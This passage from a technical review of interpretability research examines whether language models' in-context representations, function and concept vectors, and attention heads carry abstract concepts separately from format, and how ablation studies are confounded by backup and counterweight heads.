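where $h_i$ is the average for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and can then make valid predictions.

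They did consider whether the model might copy neighbours from earlier in the walk. In their baseline, a model names a neighbour correctly as soon as it has seen the current word once before. On a grid of 25 words, its accuracy after 50 words would be $1 - (24/25)^{50}$, or 87%. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which doesn't fit this baseline or a similar one that requires two sightings. But both baselines assume perfect recall, and a copying mechanism that strengthens gradually wouldn't fit them either.

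In a small causal test, Park and colleagues changed the last word's coordinates on the first two components to match those of another word. The top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. They say the components play some causal role but are not a full explanation.

### Copying as a simpler explanation

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the main results and argued that copying accounts for both the accuracy and the map. The proposed mechanism works as follows:

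1. Previous-token heads, the first half of an induction circuit, leave a trace of each word at the next position, such as a trace of "apple" at "bird".
2. When "apple" comes up again, induction heads use these traces to raise the logit of "bird".
3. Every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so these predictions are always valid, and the model doesn't need to know the grid.
4. The traces also shape the averages. Over a long walk, each neighbour precedes "apple" about equally often, so the average for "apple" contains a little of every neighbour.

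If $e_i$ is the original vector for word $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, the last step gives

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Arditi applied this formula to 16 random vectors, and a plot of the results showed a clear grid. The grid appears because mixing makes nearby words more similar than distant ones. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so every pair starts with a cosine similarity near 0. Two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have four neighbours each, so after mixing, each contains a quarter of the other and their similarity is 0.4. The similarity is 0.1 for two central words that are diagonal to each other and share two neighbours, and it remains near 0 for words in opposite corners.

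If the map is a by-product of the first step, removing induction heads should reduce accuracy but leave the map intact, while removing previous-token heads should damage both. Arditi set the outputs of each group to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and found this pattern.

| Heads removed | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid visible in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | Yes |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 40% | Yes |
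| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 30% | No |

Removing 32 random heads left the figure at about 85%. Individual activations also fitted the explanation. For example, when "plane" came before "math", the activation at "math" tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

These results don't prove that the model ignores the map, because removing heads that read the map would also reduce accuracy and leave the map intact. Arditi also points out that the explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes clearly visible only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk.

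### Does the model use the map?

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reports an experiment that deleted the map by removing a three-dimensional subspace that captured it over ten walks on the same grid. This lowered the probability on valid neighbours from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Ransome infers that the map is part of how the copying heads contribute to the answer. But if Arditi is right, the map consists of traces of preceding words, and induction heads need those traces to find what followed "apple". Deleting them could therefore impair copying even if no component uses the map to locate words.

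In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) alternated walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same words. Llama 3.1 8B represented both structures at once in perpendicular subspaces. Kowalyshyn and colleagues would expect copying to blend the two structures. They then patched the residual stream at the last token from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. In late layers, this raised the logits of the current word's grid neighbours, even those the ring prompt had never shown next to it. However, the grid prompt had presumably shown these words together, so the patch may have carried words that induction heads had already retrieved. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference of the structure operate in parallel.

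A stronger test is to ask for something the walk never shows. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed each walk with examples of a rule such as "name the word two steps down". A word and its answer never appear next to each other in the walk, so an induction head cannot copy the answer from it. Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 13B all formed the map, but their accuracy reached only about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid and was lower in most other settings. When the prompt instead listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

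The models had difficulty naming even a valid next word when formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, although they represented the map just as clearly. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely inert.

The right prompt can get a model to use a map that it would otherwise form but not use. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave Qwen 3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters a similar two-step task, preceded by up to 32 complete demonstrations. Each demonstration had its own walk, with the words in different places, plus examples of the rule and an answer. The demonstrations improved accuracy, but the query's grid could be decoded with a probe equally well with or without them.

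To test whether the models used the grid, Matsutani and colleagues removed each word's position from the directions $W$ that the probe had found:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i - P_W\,(h_i - \bar{h})$$

where $P_W$ projects onto those directions and $\bar{h}$ is the average over all words. They fitted a new probe and repeated the removal 20 times, in case the models had encoded the grid elsewhere too. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions. The extra damage from removing the grid was greater with demonstrations than without.

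The models therefore relied on the map more with demonstrations, though Matsutani and colleagues warn that some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as eliminating candidates. Probe accuracy stayed the same throughout, so it could not have revealed the change.

### When memorised tasks are not enough

The training data can also determine whether a shortcut is enough. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained small transformers on tasks of the form

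$$z = ax + by \bmod 29$$

where "mod 29" means the remainder after dividing by 29. The hidden numbers $a$ and $b$ define the task, so there are $29^2$, or 841, possible tasks. The prompt gives $x$, $y$ and $z$ for a series of examples. He and colleagues trained on some tasks and tested on others.

Suppose $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 3, and the examples show that the inputs (1, 0) give 2 and (5, 10) give 11. A model that has memorised its training tasks could search them for one that fits both examples, but it will fail if this task was not in its training data. A model that works out the task could get $a = 2$ from the first example and $b = 3$ from the second, since 10 + 30 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 29.

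A six-layer model solved unfamiliar tasks only if it had trained on at least 256 tasks. With fewer, it could at best apply familiar tasks to new inputs. As it became able to solve new tasks, its accuracy on the training tasks fell. He et al. take this as a sign that the model could no longer store all the training tasks, and so had switched from selecting a memorised task to working out the task from the examples. With exactly 256 training tasks, the ability appeared and then faded as training continued, perhaps because memorisation became dominant. A two-layer model, which has less capacity to memorise, went straight from memorising examples to solving new tasks.

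Success on new tasks shows that a model isn't just recalling memorised tasks, but it could still be using another shortcut. These tasks are linear, so adding two inputs adds their outputs. In the example above, (6, 10) is the sum of (1, 0) and (5, 10), so a model could get its output, 2 + 11 = 13, without computing $a$ or $b$.

### Two-step facts and the identity bridge

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on artificial facts that correspond to "Oshawa is in Canada" and "Canada's capital is Ottawa". The model learned both kinds of fact but could not combine them to get from Oshawa to Ottawa.

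Patching suggested that this happened because training had not required the model's representation of "Canada" as an answer to resemble its representation of "Canada" as an input. Lin and colleagues took the activation from which the model produces "Canada" and inserted it where the word "Canada" would normally appear in a question about the country's capital. The model could not then answer "Ottawa".

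They solved this by adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Canada" to "Canada". With this identity bridge, the model could answer two-step questions that were not in its training data. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified setting, where two-step reasoning requires such examples.

But a correct answer still doesn't mean that the model takes two steps. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which each input word has a row of scores, one for each possible output. The network just adds the rows:

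$$\text{scores} = W_{\text{Oshawa}} + W_{\text{country}} + W_{\text{capital}}$$

The rows for "country" and "capital" favour whole categories of output, so only Oshawa's own row can put Ottawa ahead of Rome. The network therefore links Oshawa directly to Ottawa. Lin and colleagues prove that training with the identity bridge creates this link, although the two words never appear together in training. Canada's row has high scores for both Canada and Ottawa, and training tends towards solutions that reuse such patterns. Because Oshawa's row also has a high score for Canada, it comes to favour Ottawa.

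Direct links work less well when one starting item has several two-step answers. If Oshawa has nine answers, depending on the first relation in the question, its row must give all nine high scores. A relation's row adds the same scores for every starting item, so it cannot reliably pick out the right answer. Accuracy fell as Lin and colleagues increased the number of relations from one to nine. It fell similarly in the simplified network and in GPT-2, which they take as evidence that standard transformers also tend to use the shortcut. They saw the same decline in small models built like Llama, Qwen 3 and Gemma.

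Starting with smaller weights, or keeping them small during training, improved GPT-2's accuracy on the harder versions. It also made the activation after the first step more like the activation for the bridge entity, as we would expect if the model were taking two steps.

Lin and colleagues also looked for direct links in pretrained models by leaving out the first relation. For example, they asked where "the novel was born" instead of where its author was born. After they fine-tuned the models on single facts, the author's birthplace became a more likely answer. This is weaker evidence for a direct link, because a pretrained model may interpret the question as being about the author.

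### The reply from patching

The main evidence against a pure shortcut account is the type-corrected patching in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, which makes Gemma 2 27B favour Bern. Neither a direct link from a Swiss university to the calling code 41 nor averaging the answers in the examples could produce this result.

The patching results are compatible with the failures of small models. Lin and colleagues suggest that large models learn an identity bridge from ordinary text, because repeating or restating a name requires connecting the name as an input with the name as an output. Gemma may therefore be able to take a second step that a model trained only on separate facts cannot.

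However, the reply covers only facts about countries and companies in two Gemma 2 models. It also shows only that one route to the answer passes through the country, so direct links may still supply part of the answer in ordinary prompts.

The transfers also provide no evidence about regression or grid tracing, where the shortcuts do not depend on stored facts. In grid tracing, Park and colleagues moved a word to another position and checked whether the model named that position's neighbours. This involves only one type of answer, which copying could produce. A closer equivalent of the country transfers would be to make the same change and then ask for the word two steps away. If the answer matched the new position, copying neighbours could not explain it. The Qwen 3 models would suit this test, since demonstrations already help them with the two-step task.

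## Whether the concept is separated from format and from other concepts

A model can compute and use a concept without separating it from the prompt's format or from other concepts. For example, the heads that drive the answer might carry "give the letter of the antonym" rather than just "antonym", and a patch that works in one kind of prompt might then fail in another. Opiełka and colleagues tested whether this happens.

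### One relation in three formats

The experiment used seven relations: antonym, synonym, translation, word to category ("apple" to "fruit"), cause to effect ("rain" to "wet"), present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French, and multiple-choice questions in English that the model answers with a letter. The researchers wrote 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations and ran them on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

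Opiełka and colleagues then ranked every attention head twice, once by its causal indirect effect averaged over all the formats, and once by how well its outputs group by relation under representational similarity analysis (RSA). Summing the outputs of the top causal heads gives a function vector, and they call the equivalent sum for the top RSA heads a concept vector.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by format. Those from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 across the seven relations, but function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, and format had a weaker effect (0.55 within the same type of question). This grouping is partly a result of the selection, which favours heads that show it. The number of heads that the two rankings share, given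 in the table, is more informative.

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

Most of the heads with the largest effects are therefore not the ones that track the relation best. The separation is less sharp further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 heads in each ranking have 28 in common, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 10. This overlap may only be because both kinds of head are concentrated in similar layers.

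The format effect is not explained by the fact that multiple-choice prompts call for a letter and the others for a word, because function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts called for a word. Opiełka and colleagues also tested whether causal heads that handle only the multiple-choice format were hiding what the rest have in common. They looked at three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that ranked in the top ten for all three formats, and the outputs of these heads for the same relation were also nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

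### The antonym of "salty"

To compare what the two kinds of vector do, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts. One contains three pairs of antonyms, then two translations from English into French, then the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B normally continues with the translation, giving the first fragment of the French word a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%.

They averaged each selected head's output over 50 antonym prompts in one format, summed the averages, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to the residual stream at the last token. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability.

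| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet. Answers in the multiple-choice prompts start with the bracket. So the function vector carried over the format of its source as well as the relation, while the concept vector favoured "sweet" every time.

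This example favours concept vectors. Across the relations, they usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the source format matched the prompt, and Opiełka and colleagues had chosen the number of heads and the multiplier using antonym prompts. Concept vectors also did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates but not to introduce one.

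Concept vectors taken from English prompts might have carried "English antonym" rather than "antonym". To check, the researchers used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. The vectors favoured Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive), so the language came from the mixed prompts. Function vectors carry some information about language, but it isn't specific to one language. In the larger models, function vectors taken from Spanish prompts pushed the answer towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts.

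### What nearly orthogonal vectors can share

A patching experiment suggests that function vectors contain some representation of a relation that is common across formats. Opiełka and colleagues took each head's average output in one format and inserted it into a corrupted prompt in another. In Llama 3.1 70B, inserting the best head's output raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41 from French into English and by 0.23 from multiple choice into open-ended English. When the outputs were inserted into multiple-choice prompts instead, the largest effects were only 0.01 to 0.02. The top five heads in each test included between one and four of the usual function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads.

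A head's output in a multiple-choice prompt therefore contains something that an open-ended prompt can use. This is compatible with a cosine similarity near zero. Suppose each function vector consists of a large part for the format and a small part for the relation, all at right angles and of length 1 before scaling:

$$v_{\text{antonym, open}} = 3f_{\text{open}} + r_{\text{antonym}}, \qquad v_{\text{antonym, choice}} = 3f_{\text{choice}} + r_{\text{antonym}}$$

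Each vector has a squared length of 10. The two share only $r_{\text{antonym}}$, so their cosine similarity is 1/10. Two different relations in the same format share $3f$, so their similarity is 9/10. These similarities match the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, even though the relation's part of each vector is identical in both formats.

Opiełka and colleagues argue that cosine similarity should detect a shared abstract concept if the heads held it in a consistent linear subspace. The example shows that cosine similarity may miss the concept when the format component is much larger. A better test would first subtract each format's average vector over the seven relations. In the example, this removes $3f$, which makes the antonym vectors from the two formats identical.

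*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar subtraction to build vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. Each vector is the average activation over stories that express one side minus the average over stories that express the other. In Qwen 3 8B, five ways of presenting the stories to the model gave almost the same vectors, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. The text around the stories is the same for both sides of a pair, so its contribution largely cancels. This is an easier test than Opiełka and colleagues' because the stories themselves did not change. It also concerns themes in a text rather than relations inferred from examples.

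### Instructions, examples and languages

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared function vectors extracted from short instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with vectors extracted from examples of the same task. The two methods shared only 7 of their top 20 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. In most of the models, adding both vectors improved accuracy more than adding either alone, which would fit with the vectors carrying different information. But in some cases adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from making a larger addition.

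Some causal heads, however, work across both instruction and example prompts. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) multiplied each head's output by the model's final matrix to see which words it promotes. On antonym prompts, some heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promoted "opposite" and "reverse", which describe the task instead of answering it. The researchers call these lexical task heads and distinguish them from function-vector heads. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples. The definition is lenient, because a head qualifies if, in at least 10% of prompts, one of its ten most promoted words is on a list of task words.

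Yang, Li and colleagues then averaged these heads' outputs over instructions or over examples, scaled them up, and patched them into a prompt that gave only the query, such as "Japan:". Both sources improved accuracy by similar amounts, recovering between 10% and 90% of the model's performance depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. The split between causal heads and format-independent heads therefore holds for the heads with the highest causal indirect effects, but a search that starts from what a head's output means finds heads that are both causal and format-independent.

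Function vectors for translation also generalise across target languages. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in three multilingual models, a vector taken from translations into one language also promoted correct translations into others, and that different target languages shared most of their top heads. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that most of the top translation heads in Llama 3.1 8B affect performance in the same direction and to a similar degree for all the language pairs tested. These results are consistent with Spanish vectors pushing Llama towards French. The vector seems to carry "translate" or "use another language", and the prompt determines which language.

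### Separate features with overlapping effects

Besides format, a concept can be mixed with other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* examines whether this happens in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each with four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The concepts are visible in the text, so the model doesn't have to infer them from examples, but the labels let the researchers check all four at once.

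The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, only some of which are active at a time. To measure whether a feature responds to one concept or several, they calculated

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$'s predictive importance that belongs to concept $j$, and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. A feature that helps to predict only tense scores 1. One that is equally useful for tense and voice, but not for the other two concepts, scores 0.5. The corresponding score for a concept, completeness, is high if a single feature predicts it and low if many do.

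Most features responded to one concept, so by this measure the concepts were disentangled. But they were not compact, because each concept was spread over many features. A probe usually needed about ten features before its performance levelled off.

Steering gave a different result. The researchers took the feature that correlated best with a concept, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and used a probe on the final layer to measure how every concept changed. They define selectivity as

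$$\text{selectivity}(i) = \frac{|\Delta_{i \to i}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{i \to j}|}$$

Here $\Delta_{i \to j}$ is the change in the log-odds of $j$ when the researchers steer the feature for $i$, and the sum covers the values of all other concepts. If steering the feature for "science" raises the log-odds of science by 4 and changes the log-odds of the values of tense, voice and sentiment by a total of 8, its selectivity is 0.5.

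Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three types of autoencoder, both models and two levels of correlation between concepts. The combined side effects were therefore typically larger than the intended effect, although each one could be smaller, since the total covers seven to nine values. The best features scored up to 1.29. Side effects appeared even when concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training sentences, so correlated data cannot fully explain them.

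The features did not interact, either. When the researchers steered two at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. This at first seems inconsistent with the side effects, because if two features operate in separate parts of the activation, one would expect each to control its own concept.

Steering one concept can change another even when their directions are perpendicular and their effects add up, because later layers also affect the outcome. For example, a model's activation might have two coordinates, one for "science" and one for "positive". Later layers compute the science score from the first coordinate alone, but they compute the sentiment score from the second coordinate plus half the first. Moving the activation 4 units along "science" raises the science score by 4, but it also makes the text more positive,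 raising the sentiment score by 2. Moving it 4 units along "positive" raises only the sentiment score, by 4. Doing both raises the sentiment score by 6, the sum of the separate effects.

More generally, if later layers read concept $j$ along a direction $w_j$, moving the activation a distance $\alpha$ along feature $v_i$ changes that reading by $\alpha\, w_j^{\top} v_i$. The reading stays the same only if $v_i$ is perpendicular to $w_j$, whether or not $v_i$ is perpendicular to $v_j$.

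Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, argue for perpendicular features under the further assumption that the model reads each feature along the feature's own direction, so $w_j$ equals $v_j$. They prove an upper bound on the unintended change in the output, and this bound falls as the features get closer to perpendicular. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on features that were not perpendicular, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. In 3,960 tests on arithmetic word problems, they swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another. The new name appeared in the solution 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with no penalty.

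The two papers are compatible. Fine-tuning gave Gemma a chance to adapt its later layers to the perpendicular features, but a researcher who finds perpendicular directions in an ordinary model can't assume that its later layers have adapted to them. The evidence of fewer side effects is also modest. The share of the original solution that remained after the swap rose only from 0.763 to 0.773, and changing a name should not affect the arithmetic anyway.

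To show that a latent concept is separate from others, an experimenter therefore has to change that concept and measure the others, because finding a tidy subspace is not enough. Hu and colleagues came close to doing this when they removed the last-digit directions in Llama 3 8B Instruct and checked which errors followed.

### Heads that respond to content

A concept can also be mixed with the particular objects in a prompt. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) studies this with everyday scenarios rather than lists of examples. One scenario begins "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around." and is followed by the question of where the painting is now. Replacing "North" with "South" changes the right answer, but replacing the painting with a mountain doesn't.

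For each scenario, they wrote three variants that changed the relation and three that changed only the content, for a total of 2,730 comparisons. They patched each head's output from every variant into the original prompt and measured how the logits of the two possible answers changed. Heads with larger effects when the relation changed are abstraction-sensitive, and heads with larger effects when the content changed are content-sensitive.

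They then set the outputs of the top heads of each kind to zero in Gemma 4 12B. Removing content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the correlation between the model's answers and human accuracy. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random heads did. The combined results of 15 models showed a similar pattern. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models represent abstract relations but rely mainly on pattern matching to answer as people do.

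The result resembles the split between concept vectors and function vectors, but it is less informative about how models get the right answer. People's answers in these scenarios depend heavily on content. When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of participants correctly chose "colder" for the coffee, but fewer than 1% did so for stew. A model needs information about content to reproduce such errors, so losing content-sensitive heads should make its answers less like people's. Removing these heads also reduced accuracy more than removing abstraction-sensitive heads, but the evidence for this difference was much weaker (t = 2.07, compared with 11.73 for similarity to people).

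Content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, and the random heads did not come from matching layers. Gemma 4 12B averaged only 61% on two-option questions, and an abstract mechanism might matter more in a model that solves the task reliably.

### How far the two-step puzzles go

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* tests separation differently, using two-step puzzles. The layer 24 heads in Gemma 2 27B both had a strong causal effect and represented the country consistently across input and answer types. Opiełka and colleagues mostly failed to find this combination.

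The prompts varied much less, though. The input and answer types changed, but every prompt was a comma-separated list of pairs. These results are good evidence that the country is separate from the requested attribute, but they don't show whether it is separate from format.

The similarity between these heads' outputs for different countries fell towards 0.2 as examples were added, which suggests that format is a small part of what the heads write. If all their outputs shared a large format component, as there seems to be in function vectors, the similarity would have stayed high. However, this doesn't show that Gemma represents Canada the same way in every format. It might use one direction for Canada in a list and another in a multiple-choice question.

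The studies also differ in that Opiełka and colleagues studied the relation, while Hong and colleagues studied the bridge entity. Oshawa is in Canada whether the answer is a word or a letter, but what the model has to do next depends on which it is. A model could therefore represent the country the same way in both formats but represent "name the capital" differently in each.

### An experiment across formats

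Combining the two designs would be more conclusive than using either alone. Researchers could write the geography puzzles in three formats (comma-separated lists in English, the same lists in French, and multiple-choice questions) and then run the following test on Gemma 2 27B.

1. Select the country-carrying heads using only English lists and half of the countries, and keep this set fixed.
2. Take the heads' outputs from a prompt in one format that asks for the calling code of a Swiss university's country.
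3. Patch them into a prompt in another format that asks for the capital of a British city's country. If that prompt is multiple-choice, include London and Bern among the options and assign the letters at random, so that the patch cannot succeed by carrying a letter.
4. Record whether the answer changes to Bern, and separately whether it is still a capital and still in the form that the receiving prompt requires.
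5. Repeat the patch with a British university in the source prompt. The country is now the same in both prompts, so any loss of accuracy must come from something else that the patch carried, such as the format.

A failed patch could mean that the heads encode the country differently in each format, or that they encode it in the same way but the format information in the patch disrupts the answer. To distinguish these cases, researchers could add only the difference between two countries within the source format:

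$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{receiving}} + \left(\bar{h}_{\text{Switzerland, source}} - \bar{h}_{\text{Britain, source}}\right)$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is an average over many prompts. Anything the source format contributes equally to both averages cancels. The possible results then have different explanations.

| Whole output patched | Only the difference added | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
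| Bern, in the right form | Bern, in the right form | The country is separate from format |
| London, or the wrong form | Bern, in the right form | The heads carry both, in separable parts |
| London, or the wrong form | London | The code for the country depends on the format |

The third explanation would also require checking that adding the difference works when both prompts have the same format. The same design could test the relation, using the difference between "capital" and "calling code" instead of the difference between two countries. If that difference transferred between lists and multiple-choice questions, the near-orthogonality of function vectors would mostly reflect a large format component, and the relation would be better separated from format than it appears.

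## Whether removing the identified heads removes the ability

If a few attention heads supply the country in the Oshawa prompt, removing them should stop the model from answering Ottawa. Hong and colleagues did not try this in Gemma 2 27B. The result might be hard to interpret, because a model can keep an ability after losing the heads that normally provide it.

### Two heads that can each supply the country

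Suppose a model solves 90% of the geography puzzles and has two heads, A and B, that handle the country. The heads might work in parallel, so that either can supply the country alone, or in a chain, in which A passes the country to B and B passes it on.

| Heads removed | Accuracy if parallel | Accuracy if a chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 10% |
| A and B | 10% | 10% |

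Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that the parallel heads do nothing. Removing both reveals the mistake. If $L$ is the loss of accuracy, the interaction between the heads is

$$I_{AB} = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B$$

Subtracting the losses from removing each head alone from the loss from removing both gives 80 − 0 − 0 = 80 points for the parallel heads and 80 − 80 − 80 = −80 points for the chain. The result would be 0 if the two individual losses added up to the joint loss.

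*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of parallel heads in GPT-2 small, using sentences like those about John and Mary. Removing the three heads that copy the right name, out of the model's 144, lowers that name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads for this task. Removing the backups along with the three main heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

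### Self-repair

Self-repair is the tendency of later components, or backups, to make up for a removed one. When Gong and colleagues removed the three copying heads, the backups' direct contribution to the right name's lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. To test whether this increase protected the answer, they removed the copying heads again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The lead fell by 0.57 logits more than in the first removal.

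Backup heads do little until other heads are removed, so a search of the intact model can easily miss them. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. Given one of the eight documented backups and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed three other heads, even though this did similar damage, so the method finds backups for the particular set of heads removed.

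They also applied the method to induction heads in eight other models. In all eight, adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

The word "backup" suggests that a head switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. On their account, some components always push against a signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal releases the pressure. They write a later component's contribution to the right answer as

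$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal no longer favours either answer. "Own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight. If own is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although it seems to compensate for the lost signal.

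Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In each model, they varied the signal from one or two MLP neurons that carried just over half the total effect. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The proportion may differ elsewhere, because they chose directions whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the John and Mary task followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' response grew gradually as they removed more of the copying heads.

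A model may have only a limited amount of copy suppression to reduce when heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia 410M, one after another. As the removals continued, backup heads responded more strongly and the heads that suppress copying did so less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression was left. Removing one or two heads may therefore look harmless even when removing ten would not be.

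Ahmad and colleagues' account also helps explain why ablation methods disagree. If $v$ is the value that replaces an activation, it sets the signal to

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the activation's values for a true statement and its false counterpart. For a true statement, $\Delta$ is the false value minus the true one. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, so $m$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2. Replacing its output with 2 gives a signal of 0, as intended. Replacing it with 0 gives −2, which is twice as strong as the signal from an actual false statement. Zero ablation has then supplied evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one.

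### Heads that work against the right answer

Wang found heads in three Pythia models that push the output away from the right answer even when no heads have been removed. Each prompt gives four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, labelled A or B by an unstated rule, and the model must label a fifth pair. One family of rules uses comparisons, such as whether the pair's sum is greater than 7, and the other tests whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

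To assign roles to the heads, Wang kept the fifth pair fixed and changed the rule that the examples demonstrated, which shifts the model's preference between the labels. Wang then measured how much of this shift each head could account for through its direct effect on the output. A head is a writer if it accounts for at least 5% of the shift in the right direction, and a canceller if it accounts for at least 5% in the wrong direction.

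The table shows what happened when Wang set these heads' outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. The last three columns give the change in the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

| Rules and model | Cancellers | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | 6 of 384 heads | 54.6% → 61.4% | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
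| Comparison, 1B | 4 of 128 | 57.6% → 60.0% | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Comparison, 1.4B | 4 of 384 | 60.8% → 65.4% | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Divisibility, 410M | 3 of 384 | 55.6% → 59.0% | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Divisibility, 1B | 6 of 128 | 54.6% → 58.2% | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | 4 of 384 | 56.2% → 59.8% | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. The effect of removing both groups is within 0.09 of the sum of their separate effects, so there is little sign of the redundancy seen in GPT-2 small. In the first row, the two effects cancel out, so removing all 14 heads together hides them. They cancel less exactly with mean ablation, where removing both groups changes the result by −0.17.

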